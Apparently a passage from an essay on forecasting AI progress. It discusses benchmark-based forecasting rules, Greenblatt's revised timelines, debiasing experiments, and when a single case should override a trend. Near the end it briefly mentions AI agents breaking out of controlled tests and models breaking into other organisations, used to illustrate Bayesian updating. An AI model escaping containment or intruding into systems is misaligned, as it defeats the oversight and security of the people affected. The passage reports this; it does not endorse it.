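Her three possible forecasts, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is, average 20%, so the rule is coherent. Astra scored 167. She records the score and the date and lowers her forecast to 19%. The 99.9% headline score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't change her forecast, because she had no row for that test. If she thought the test was important, she should have added a row for it in advance and specified which harness's score she would use.

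She may see something she hadn't imagined, and a good rule lets her depart from it if she writes down why. After a few years she can check whether her departures were more accurate than the rule. She should also decide in advance what to do if Epoch AI changes its scale. The Manifold prediction market question *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* resolves using the official scores at the end of the year, adjusted to be comparable if their meaning changes.

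Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research revised his timelines in a similar way in August 2025. He had seen fairly good arguments that progress would be very fast that year, which might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by then. GPT-5's was about two hours and 17 minutes, nearly two doublings short. He concluded that progress had been only somewhat faster than the historical rate.

A year later, Greenblatt was wrong in the other direction. thezvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In November, METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but because Greenblatt had given a number, he and others could see how far off he was.

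### Whether people can correct themselves

Warning people about availability does little by itself. In a 1978 experiment on causes of death, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues told participants what might bias their estimates and asked them to avoid it, but the participants were unable to.

Specific instructions work better than general ones. In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed evidence about it. Asking them to be objective did not reduce their bias towards the study that agreed with them. The bias disappeared when they were told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way had it found the opposite result. However, the experiment tested loyalty to an opinion, not ease of recall.

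Deliberately recalling counterexamples may backfire. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, asked people to list ways an event could have turned out differently. Those who had to list ten became more convinced that the actual outcome had been predictable, apparently because they found it hard to think of that many. This is the felt-ease effect, which did not appear in the largest replications, so the danger may be small. A forecaster can still avoid it by stopping at two or three counterexamples.

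Base rates help more when people get them as counts. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995), Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave people problems that required combining a base rate with new evidence. People reasoned correctly 16% of the time with percentages and 46% of the time with counts such as "10 out of every 1,000".

Training that includes base rates modestly improves real forecasts. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested a lesson of under an hour in a four-year series of forecasting tournaments. The lesson taught people to start with comparable past cases, among other habits, and improved their accuracy scores by 6% to 11% over a control group. None of these experiments concerned AI, where comparable past cases are harder to find.

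### When one case should override the trend

Someone who had extended the trend for models without reasoning would have expected a best score of about 145 in September 2026, 22 points below Astra's. When the first o1 models came out in September 2024, their scores showed little sign of a change. Epoch AI later fitted a range for the older trend that reached 137.8 that week, and o1-mini scored 136.6. The full o1 model scored above the range three months later. A forecaster who understood in September 2024 that OpenAI had found a new way to train models had good reason to distrust the old trend before any model scored above its range.

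Public scores also leave out models that companies haven't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found scores for Anthropic's models, including internal ones, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI itself. Naam objects that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites economists who think higher spending explains much of the acceleration.

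The first instance of a kind of failure can justify a large revision on its own. Suppose that before July 2026 a forecaster was 90% sure that AI agents would break out of only one controlled test in 10,000, and gave a 10% chance to a rate of one in 100. A break-out is 100 times as probable at the higher rate, so hearing of one should raise her probability for that rate from 10% to 92%. She could not have learned this from a trend, because the count had been zero. By contrast, one more fraud with a cloned voice should barely change the estimate of someone who already expects hundreds a year.

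Almost any event is the first of its kind if the description is detailed enough, so a reader who hears that an event is a first should ask whether she had thought the general kind of event improbable. She should also check that it came first. For example, the tests in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations began in April, three months before the Hugging Face breach.
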